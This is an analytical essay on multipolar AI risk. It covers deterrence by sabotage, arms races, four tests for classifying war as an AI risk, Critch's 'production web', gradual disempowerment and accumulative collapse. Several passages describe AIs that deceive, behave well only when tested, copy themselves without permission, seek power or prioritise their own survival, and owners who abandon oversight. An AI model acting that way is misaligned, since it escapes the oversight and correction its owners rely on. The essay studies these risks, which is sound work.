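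Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But they could make billions of smaller trades, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would add to what both sides would lose in a war. This works only while humans have something worth buying, and only with AIs that couldn't easily overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein treat all the AIs as one player for simplicity, so their model doesn't show whether misaligned AIs would unite.

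Trade may keep the peace between states for the same reason. AI could weaken that protection if it let each country make what it used to import from the other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could deter a rival from suddenly pulling ahead in AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI could expect sabotage ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres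 far from cities and make them more open to outside scrutiny.

In the example, B might spend 5 on sabotage and keep A's chance of winning at 0.6. B could then hope for a share between 30 and 50, which would often be better than a war worth 30, even after subtracting the 5 spent on sabotage. If A expected this, it might not try to pull ahead.

The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* notes that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop an AI programme. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to prevent the other from doing something that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a government might do so again if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself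 at great speed. In that case, the threat would become believable only when power was already shifting and little time was left to negotiate.

Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent if the victim mistook it for the first stage of a larger attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize some of these difficulties. They say that technical work alone can't solve problems such as setting thresholds for escalation, signalling intent and watching rival projects.

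### Racing to be first

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* argues that a race between the United States and China would be dangerous in three ways. A country that races could lose the race or provoke a war, and everyone could lose control of the AI. Fear of one danger can make another worse. For example, an official who thinks defeat would be intolerable may accept a large risk of losing control of the AI.

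In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a lead in AI, because it could then slow down for safety and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* replies that this assumes China would not launch a preventive war before the United States gained that lead. In Fearon's model, a larger expected lead gives the other side more reason to attack early, unless the leader can make a promise that will still bind it once it is ahead.

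The paper also suggests that China is probably not racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. It cites less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and notes that even the United States has loosened some controls on exporting advanced chips to China. But China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

Even rivals have some reason to help each other, since no country benefits if another loses control of a superintelligent AI. The paper recommends sharing methods for aligning AI, and compares this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information about permissive action links during the Cold War. These devices make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorization but, like alignment, they can't stop a president who orders an attack.

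## Does such a war count as existential risk from AI?

The war over the strait could kill most of humanity without being an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. Even if it were one, people could disagree about whether to blame AI, since governments fought world wars and built nuclear weapons without it.

### Could a war be existential?

The Second World War killed about 75 million people, roughly 3% of everyone alive at the time. A war that killed 99% of today's population would still leave about 80 million survivors. To be existential, it would have to kill them too or make recovery impossible.

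Nuclear weapons alone would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team studied how AI could cause extinction and concluded that some people would most likely survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads exploded. Humans live in too many places to target, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that he knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how one could permanently end civilization, though he expects the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot. However, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats famine after a nuclear winter as a potential cause of extinction.

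AI would therefore probably have to make the war much deadlier. Vermeer's team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. A few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. To kill everyone, the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

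Vermeer argues that none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, human helpers who kept its secret, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed. This is a serious objection to the rival-principals case, because a government that wants control of a strait has no reason to kill the last survivors on a remote island.

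*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war that avoids part of this objection. Automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and come to see one another as expendable. Tens of millions of drones guard their borders. Leaders who want to look tough write stricter rules for when the drones strike back, and each counterattack crosses another threshold and triggers a larger one. The machines can keep fighting even as the people they defend die out. Nobody wants extinction in this scenario. However, it doesn't explain how the drones would reach people far from any battlefield. To cause extinction, the war would probably also need to involve a weapon that spreads by itself or ruins the whole planet.

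Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI in control of the world could have billions of years to kill any remaining humans. This reply works better for misaligned AIs than for obedient AI armies, because surviving commanders could still order the armies to stop.

### Four tests applied to one war

Adding detail to the story of the strait makes it easier to compare ways of deciding whether a war is an AI risk. In this version, every AI system tries to do what its government wants. One government's AI learns to track the other's missile submarines. The second government fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate, so it attacks first. When it starts to lose, it releases a pathogen that its own AI designed as a last resort, hoping to force a ceasefire, and the pathogen kills everyone on Earth.

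Under the *misalignment test*, a catastrophe is an AI risk only if an AI sought power against its principal's wishes. No AI did so in this war, so it doesn't count. Hadshar limits her review to misaligned power-seeking, much as Carlsmith does in his report. She notes that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit focused on misuse and loss of control, and that other scholars have identified interactions among many agents as a separate pathway. Limiting the scope this way keeps research manageable and focuses it on a problem that engineers might solve, but it doesn't imply that wars between aligned systems are unlikely.

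The *counterfactual test* measures how much AI raised the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose that without AI there would be a 10% chance of a great-power war this century, and a 1% chance that such a war would be existential. Suppose also that AI raises these chances to 15% and 10%.

| | Chance of war | Chance that a war is existential | Existential risk from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
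| **AI only makes war more likely** | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| **AI only makes war deadlier** | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **AI does both** | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

AI adds 1.4 percentage points of risk in this example, mostly by making war deadlier. If AI prevented no wars, two-thirds of the wars that occur with AI would have happened without it, but only one in fifteen of the existential wars would have been existential without it. Someone who studies only how wars start could therefore miss most of the danger.

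In the story of the strait, AI contributed both to the outbreak of the war and to the death toll. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI could also raise the risk of war without taking part in the fighting. If AI made submarines easier to find, a frightened government might fire missiles that use no AI, on the orders of human generals. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, calls such dangers "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI". AI could also give countries new things to fight over. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests data centres, chip factories and raw materials.

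Nobody can observe the world without AI, so its effect on the risk is hard to judge. According to a RAND newsletter, RAND researchers found six ways AI could cause a major war but thought it probably wouldn't. AI might even prevent wars. If it halved the chance of war to 5% but raised the chance that a war would be existential to 10%, the risk would be 0.5%, five times the 0.1% without AI. If AI also improved defences against disease so much that only 1% of wars were existential, the risk would fall to 0.05%, half the figure without AI. A government that can't stop AI altogether may learn more by comparing fast development with slow development than by comparing AI with no AI.

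The *responsibility test* assigns the catastrophe to whoever intended the killing. Critch and Tsimerman use this approach to classify *omnicides*, events that kill all or almost all humans. Their five categories are unintentional omnicide and intentional omnicide by states, institutions, individuals or AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first one listed.

Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some people. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a single deliberate murder that causes mass death as collateral damage makes the whole event mass murder. The government in the story meant its pathogen to kill some people, so this is an intentional omnicide by a state. In another of their scenarios, a robotics company at war with its government releases lethal pathogens and keeps the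 vaccine as a bargaining chip. The pathogens might be the same as the government's, but this counts as an omnicide by an institution because a company released them.

This approach can hide what an AI did. If a misaligned AI had tricked both governments into fighting, the omnicide would still be classified under states, because the governments meant to kill people and states come before AI in the list. The taxonomy also covers only events that result from AI, so it can't be used to decide whether AI contributed enough for an event to count. A category for events that kill almost everyone can also include catastrophes from which the survivors recover.

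Under the *remedy test*, a risk belongs to the field whose policies could have prevented it. Better alignment would not have stopped the war over the strait. A treaty against using AI to track submarines might have stopped it, and limits on AI tools for designing pathogens might have kept it from killing everyone. Both are AI policies. A settlement over the strait would also have prevented the war, but that is ordinary diplomacy. The test therefore makes the war partly an AI risk, and that classification can change whenever someone thinks of a new policy.

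### Structural causes and risk factors

The remedy test draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument that people's ideas of what went wrong shape the solutions they look for. Someone who sees AI risk as *misuse* will try to stop malicious people, and someone who sees it as *accidents* will try to make engineers more careful. Both assume that changing one person's behaviour would make a big difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a *structural* perspective for situations in which the danger would stay about the same if any one person acted differently. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off.

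One of their examples is the First World War. On a prominent but disputed account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a huge war. The trains worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. The submarine-tracking AI in the story of the strait could play a similar role.

Whittlestone argues, however, that it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, because incentives may also contribute to accidents and misuse. For example, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 after detecting the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they worried that an overcautious car would look bad beside competitors' cars. A better question is how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

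Toby Ord makes a different distinction in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020). An *existential risk*, such as an asteroid, could itself destroy humanity's potential. A *risk factor* raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could destroy that potential directly. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and thought that removing any possibility of great-power war would cut this by about a tenth, or one in sixty in absolute terms. That would make war a far bigger contributor than asteroids, even if no war could cause extinction by itself.

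*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes how a war between great powers could make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI safety, and how worsening relations could intensify technological competition. War is therefore a risk factor for an AI catastrophe, and AI may also make war more likely.

Ord's contributions can't simply be added, because they overlap. Suppose AI is necessary for 6 percentage points of existential risk and great-power hostility for 3, including 2 points for which both are necessary. Removing AI would lower the risk by 6 points and removing hostility would lower it by 3, but removing both would lower it by 7, not 9. A war made possible by AI belongs in the overlap, so an AI specialist and a peace negotiator can both correctly claim they might prevent it.

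Other writers count such dangers as AI risk even when no AI goes rogue. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list an "AI race" separately from rogue AIs, malicious use and organizational failures. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* presents a separate argument that advanced AI could create or worsen situations in which competition forces everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. One example is an arms race. Another is a market in which companies use AI to find more effective pesticides whose harms are harder to trace, and take business from more scrupulous companies.

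AI Impacts also gives two counterarguments. The first is that it isn't obvious such competition could become bad enough to threaten humanity, and AI Impacts knows of no case where it has. The second is that AI might improve matters, for instance by showing countries where they stand in an arms race, since racing is worthwhile partly because the winner is uncertain. The lack of a past case is weak evidence against extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. The second counterargument is stronger, because the argument for risk depends on AI's overall effect, which examples of harm don't establish.

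### Effects on estimates and priorities

Two forecasters can give the same figure for existential risk from AI while worrying about different things. In this example, takeover by misaligned AI and war between aligned systems cannot both happen.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeover by misaligned AI** | 5% | 1% |
| **Existential war in a world with AI** | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| **Existential war in a world without AI** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
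| **AI risk under the misalignment test** | 5% | 1% |
| **AI risk under the counterfactual test** | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Under the misalignment test, A seems five times as worried as B. Under the counterfactual test they seem to agree, although A would spend most of the money on alignment and B would spend most of it on preventing war. A published estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which catastrophes it includes. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% leaves out wars between aligned systems, while the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers counted wars that AI had made worse.

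Ord's own estimate for unaligned AI is also 10%. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it combines a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that people then fail to stay in charge of their future. It is unclear whether that failure includes a war between governments that still control their AI systems.

The choice of test also affects who works on the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says that AI companies' safety frameworks generally assess what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks. A company that follows these rules might discover that its model can help design a pathogen, but it wouldn't learn whether two governments were about to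 fight. Chin treats geopolitical risk as a separate category.

If AI researchers leave war to peace researchers, they may be leaving it to a shrinking field. Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it. *What we're missing* argues that structural risks could be catastrophic even if developers design AI safely and people use it responsibly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend bringing in historians and social scientists, who study how disasters happen without anyone wanting them, and creating international norms and institutions. For those norms and institutions to work, countries would have to agree on the problem and on what limits to set, and be able to detect and punish violations.

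A broad definition also has a drawback. Ord warned that once people accept the idea of risk factors, they may drift into worthy general causes, such as better education, and neglect specific dangers that few others are addressing. "Preventing war" could become one of them. An agreement not to use AI to track missile submarines would be a much narrower goal, though the countries best at tracking them would have the least reason to sign.

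## How competition can undo the alignment of AI systems

Rivalry between the owners of AI systems can also end in catastrophe without a war. Companies and governments that know how to make their systems do what they want may decide they would fall behind if they did, because close supervision slows them down and their rivals have given it up. Aligned systems could then give way to misaligned ones that nobody can stop.

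### The production web

Critch told a detailed version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff and settle disputes without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and eventually replaces some chief executives.

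The most automated companies can negotiate faster than anyone else, and they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials or electricity, some construct buildings, and some run robot factories that can make almost anything. Together they form the *production web*, which can operate without input from other companies. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

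Critch described the next step when readers questioned him. At first, each automated chief executive meets its board of directors regularly, and the directors correct it when it misunderstands what they want. But the board comes to see these meetings as slow bureaucracy that makes the company uncompetitive, and it tells the system to act without holding them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, the directors tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach.

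Governments lose track of what the companies are doing, partly because the companies have replaced ordinary money with digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the factories for their basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and, as in Critch's flash economy, they gradually use up oxygen and other things that humans need and machines don't, until humans die out.

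### A process that any agent can carry out

Critch calls the pressure behind this story a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

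Critch retells the story with different details to show that the production web has the same property. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In every version, automation increases and humans die out at the end.

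He also applies the idea to war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and announce that they will answer any attack by annihilating the enemy. If the systems launch the response automatically, a malfunction could start a war that kills everyone. Putting human officers in charge of the launch may not help, because they have public orders to retaliate and the faulty system would report an attack. Better detectors would lower the risk, and so would ending the practice of answering one huge threat with another.

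If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take over its role. Changing one company's AI might even be harder than changing the rules for everyone, just as persuading one person to leave the group can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch recommends both reducing competitive pressure and giving each AI a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in charge. He also points out that some robust processes are good. For example, companies might compete to supply governments with better ways of regulating AI.

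The retellings illustrate the idea of robustness but are weak evidence for it, because the same person wrote them all and chose their endings. They also omit a version in which an automated company tries to save its owners.

### At which decision does an aligned system turn on its owners?

Christiano raised this problem in a public exchange with Critch. He argued that an aligned company would also automate its work, join the web and invest as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If oxygen were running out, the company would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as to secure electricity for its factories. It would also have explained the danger to the board much earlier, since nobody in the story wants the outcome. Christiano asked Critch which decision would be the first where such a system acted against its shareholders.

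His own answer was that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary way. They know they could do something much better for their owners, but they don't care. If he is right, the situation in the story is dangerous only to the extent that engineers have failed to align each system with its owner.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas 1 would stay 1. A system that is very close to perfect might therefore lead to disaster after enough decisions. This arithmetic applies only if each error builds on the last and nobody corrects them. The board meetings were a way to correct errors, so whether the argument applies depends largely on why the boards gave them up.

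In Critch's account, companies give up human values because they fail to bargain with one another. They can easily make deals that increase production, but agreeing on how to protect something as complicated as human values is much harder. Each board accepts a little less control over its own system and wishes the others would not do the same. Each system remains obedient in the sense that it speeds up because its board told it to.

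Christiano didn't accept that such a system was aligned. His central examples of misalignment included an AI that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants, and an AI that behaves well only when someone can check. He agreed, though, that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

One reader suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work the meetings involve. If a small team could fix the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the board has made a bad decision under pressure. If fixing it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, engineers never really solved the alignment problem.

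Another reader showed how two nearly aligned systems could produce a terrible result. Suppose 90% of what each system values is what humans value and 10% is control of resources, and training has taught each to make its best response to whatever the other does. They might then compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. But the same reader argued that a system that planned by asking what its owners would approve of would not behave like this, and that systems that bargain so badly might also be bad at acquiring resources.

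A third objection came from a reader who thought governments would intervene. The reader said that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce about 40% of the world's output and have an even larger share of the computing industry. These governments are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would tell them that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. The reader therefore thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans went extinct at 10% or more this century. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

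Christiano's question exposes a gap in Critch's story, which never identifies a point at which a system that still cares about its owners lets them suffocate. The production web therefore doesn't show that aligned AIs would kill the people they serve. But owners who could have aligned systems might choose not to keep them, in which case people would still suffocate. Critch gives a believable reason why owners might make that choice, and Christiano's argument doesn't rule it out.

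The two also drew different practical conclusions. Critch thought that large technology companies would work on alignment anyway, so a new researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries can reach agreements. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that commercial pressure might not make AI systems safe enough because customers might be satisfied with systems that only seemed to do a good job.

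### When owners loosen their oversight

In the production web, owners supervise their systems less, systems with fewer constraints gain market share, and people lose the leverage that made institutions serve them. These three mechanisms can also operate separately.

Looser supervision can do harm even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose an automated chief executive makes a thousand decisions a week, and its board would object to one of them. At that same error rate, a board that reviews the decisions every week has one mistake to undo each time, while a board that reviews them once a year has 52, and the company may have made many later decisions that depend on them.

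This mechanism is probably the easiest of the three to reverse, because the owners are still in charge when they make the choice. A law could require every large company to hold the meetings, and an inspector could check whether they took place. A board that wanted to meet its system more often might welcome the law, since it would bind competitors too. Ensuring that the meetings were useful would be harder, because directors who no longer understood the business might approve whatever the system proposed.

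Competition might also change the systems themselves, if companies train them to win customers and dishonest methods work best. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tests this possibility with language models.

### When less constrained systems grow faster

Some owners may refuse to loosen their control. Whether they can hold out depends on how much this costs them. Suppose that systems under careful human control start with 90% of the world's resources and grow by 20% in each period, while unconstrained systems start with 10% and grow by 25%. The two groups have equal resources after *n* periods, where

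0.9 × 1.20<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.1 × 1.25<sup>*n*</sup>

so *n* = ln 9 / ln(1.25/1.20), or about 54. The result is very sensitive to the gap between the growth rates.

| Growth of constrained systems | Growth of unconstrained systems | Periods until they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | About 54 |
| 24% | 25% | About 270 |
| 24.9% | 25% | About 2,700 |

Christiano claimed that preserving human values takes so few resources that this kind of competition would be too weak to matter "before the end of time", unless alignment itself turned out to be hard. The last row supports this claim. An economy growing 25% per period would take about 825 periods to multiply by 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would have to stop long before then, and even after 825 periods the constrained systems would still hold about 82% of all resources.

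The first row is much less reassuring. If a period is a year, the constrained systems lose their majority within a human lifetime. If AI has sped up the economy so much that a period is a month, they lose it in four and a half years. By then they would be about 19,000 times richer than when they started. Their owners need not be poor, but they could no longer count on outvoting or outfighting the others.

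Christiano's claim therefore depends on the gap being small, and he gave a reason to expect this. People who want to preserve human values can invest nearly everything they have, as their rivals do, and live well on the small remainder. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved only 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.

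But people would have to save far more than they do now. Christiano put the current global savings rate at about 25%. If the constrained group kept saving at that rate while the unconstrained group saved everything, the unconstrained group would grow 10,000-fold in the time the constrained group grew tenfold, and the constrained group's share would fall from 90% to under 1%. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could bring a significant advantage early on.

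Christiano pointed out that taxes could close the gap. In the first row of the table, the constrained group would keep its 90% share if the unconstrained group handed over 3.6% of its wealth in each period. This would work only if the constrained group could collect the tax and the unconstrained systems couldn't move to a country that didn't charge it. Christiano thought that competition between low-tax countries would shift wealth more slowly than war, in which the winner can take it. If so, the growth calculation leaves out war, the most dangerous part of the competition, and faster-growing systems might attack before they reached parity.

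Christiano also asked why people who cared only about power should grow faster. Critch imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group that cares only about efficiency takes over business and makes A more productive. B feels threatened and copies the group's methods. The efficiency-minded groups in both cultures then cooperate because they want the same thing, and they eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from. This resembles Wei Dai's idea that groups whose members all share the same values can coordinate better.

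Christiano found the cooperation hard to believe. An American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese widget makers, so that the world would have more widgets, would lose money and shrink. Competition favours companies that look after themselves, and such companies have to bargain with one another like everybody else. Critch answered that automated companies would be better at finding deals that benefit both sides. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they would find deals with each other more easily than companies whose owners care about people would.

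### Natural selection and the breeder's objection

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Natural selection can act on any population whose members differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors, and AI systems could meet all three conditions. Developers build many models, base new ones on old ones, and run more copies of those that do well. Over many generations, the most common systems would be those with traits that help them spread. Hendrycks worried that these traits would include deceiving people, gathering power and putting the system's own survival ahead of human interests.

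The main objection is that people do the selecting. Dogs are friendlier than the wolves they descend from because people preferred to keep and breed the friendly ones. If customers want honest and obedient AIs, companies will make more copies of those AIs, and competition will improve alignment.

However, breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They can tell when a dog bites, but people might not notice that an AI behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Customers may also want things that harm other people, as the owner of a ruthless trading system might. The objection is strong as long as people decide which systems to copy and can judge the results. It fails if AIs copy themselves without permission, or if the companies choosing the systems are also automated.

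The growth calculation also shows a limit to Hendrycks's argument. Selection works quickly only when traits make a large difference to success. If honest AIs earn nearly as much as dishonest ones, the dishonest ones could take a very long time to displace them, and people could use that time to change the rules.

### Can good values compete?

Carlsmith takes the argument further in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, where he considers what would happen over the very long term if engineers had solved alignment. He begins by separating a worker from the values the worker serves. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He argues that humans will almost certainly be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but that human values could still compete if capable AIs served them.

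He then distinguishes two ways they might lose. The first is that competition can leave everyone worse off, as an arms race does. He is fairly hopeful about this problem because every participant has a reason to coordinate. The boards in the production web face this problem. The second, harder problem is that good values may themselves be a handicap. This would contradict the strategy-stealing assumption, under which people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals.

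His main example is a "locust-like" AI that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such an AI might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. An AI that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would not copy this strategy. It also could not offer the locust-like AI a deal to slow down, because burning resources is what that AI wants. Good agents might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, spend time reflecting on what is right, or have to protect fragile human bodies.

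To stop such systems from winning, people might have to ban their creation or limit growth and military power everywhere. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to enforce these rules could become a tyranny or stop all progress. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of such control.

One commenter replied that locusts would do less damage than Carlsmith feared, because they could not take what others already held if galaxies are easier to defend than to conquer. The commenter considered this about 80% likely, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Someone in the audience suggested banning locusts and allowing every other set of values. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if locusts were the only problem, but said people would still have to consider the other possible handicaps.

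A similar choice could come up long before galaxies are at stake. A company willing to ruin a region's water supply to expand slightly faster has an advantage over one that isn't. In this case, though, the company's owners live on the same planet and may accept a law that stops everyone from doing it.

### When institutions no longer need people

Humans could also lose control because institutions stop depending on them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

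In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Most people can buy things like coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. If AI did nearly all the work, this income would disappear unless governments replaced it. Companies would sell less to people and more to other automated companies. Even before then, people might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers turn to AI sooner.

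States would change in a similar way. Governments have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could tax AI companies and defend itself with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so ideas that destroyed the communities that held them tended to die out. AIs could keep spreading such ideas no matter what happened to people.

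Citizens might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for instance by voting for higher taxes on automated companies. But the companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would weaken voters further. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this, and that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

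They describe a milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse outcome, *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford land, energy or food because automated companies outbid them. The milder outcome might be pleasant to live in, and it counts as an existential catastrophe only if humanity permanently loses the chance to direct most of its resources.

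The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people are treated well because their labour is needed. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and this gave them a reason to use violence rather than grant them rights. People who do no paid work, such as young children and pensioners, are often well protected. But pensioners have votes and savings, and children have parents who work, so their safety may depend indirectly on the leverage of others.

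Ownership might also replace labour as a source of power. Ordinary people could keep directing the economy without working in it if they held shares in automated companies and aligned AIs managed those shares for them. Share ownership would have to be widespread before wages collapsed, and courts would have to keep enforcing property rights afterwards. Carlsmith thinks the clearest statement of the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment* is that good values may bring competitive disadvantages that technical alignment doesn't remove.

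Aligned advisers could also help by telling voters early that they were losing influence and suggesting what to do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if the change happens in small steps that each seem worthwhile, or if voters in every country fear that protecting themselves would leave them poorer than their neighbours. It is less convincing if a few large countries can agree on a tax.

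### Collapse after many small disruptions

Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow path to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, an existential catastrophe instead comes from one abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI.

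Her main scenario is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of all wealth. Fake videos have made people unsure what to believe, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are full of security flaws. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and they don't trust anyone enough to work together to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

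Institutions fail in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* they can thrive after they stop serving people. Much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario also comes from people who misuse AI systems, and that damage can happen even if competition doesn't make the systems less aligned.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But civilization survived COVID-19, even though it reached nearly every country, and interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

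The accumulative hypothesis also depends on how much people repair between disruptions. Suppose each disruption permanently removes 5% of a society's remaining ability to recover. After fourteen disruptions, the society has lost about half of its original ability. If people repair most of the damage each time, so only 1% is lost permanently, fourteen disruptions remove about 13%.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to monitor the problems better. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one part of society and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves open how to set the thresholds for raising an alarm. The same bodies could look for gradual disempowerment by measuring what share of national income still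 reaches households and how many important decisions people could still reverse.

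## Rival colonial powers as a historical comparison

Between about 1500 and 1914, European states took control of most of the Americas, Africa and southern Asia while repeatedly fighting one another. Some people who worry about AI see this as evidence that rivalry among powerful AIs wouldn't protect humans. The European powers did often divide other people's land by agreement, but some weaker peoples used the rivalry to stay independent.

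### The argument from colonial history

Daniel Kokotajlo made the argument in a comment on Wei Dai's essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai had rejected Robin Hanson's hope that AIs' own laws would also protect human property. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American prophet who reasons as Hanson does and advises his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and join alliances, so that the laws and balance of power among European states will protect it too.

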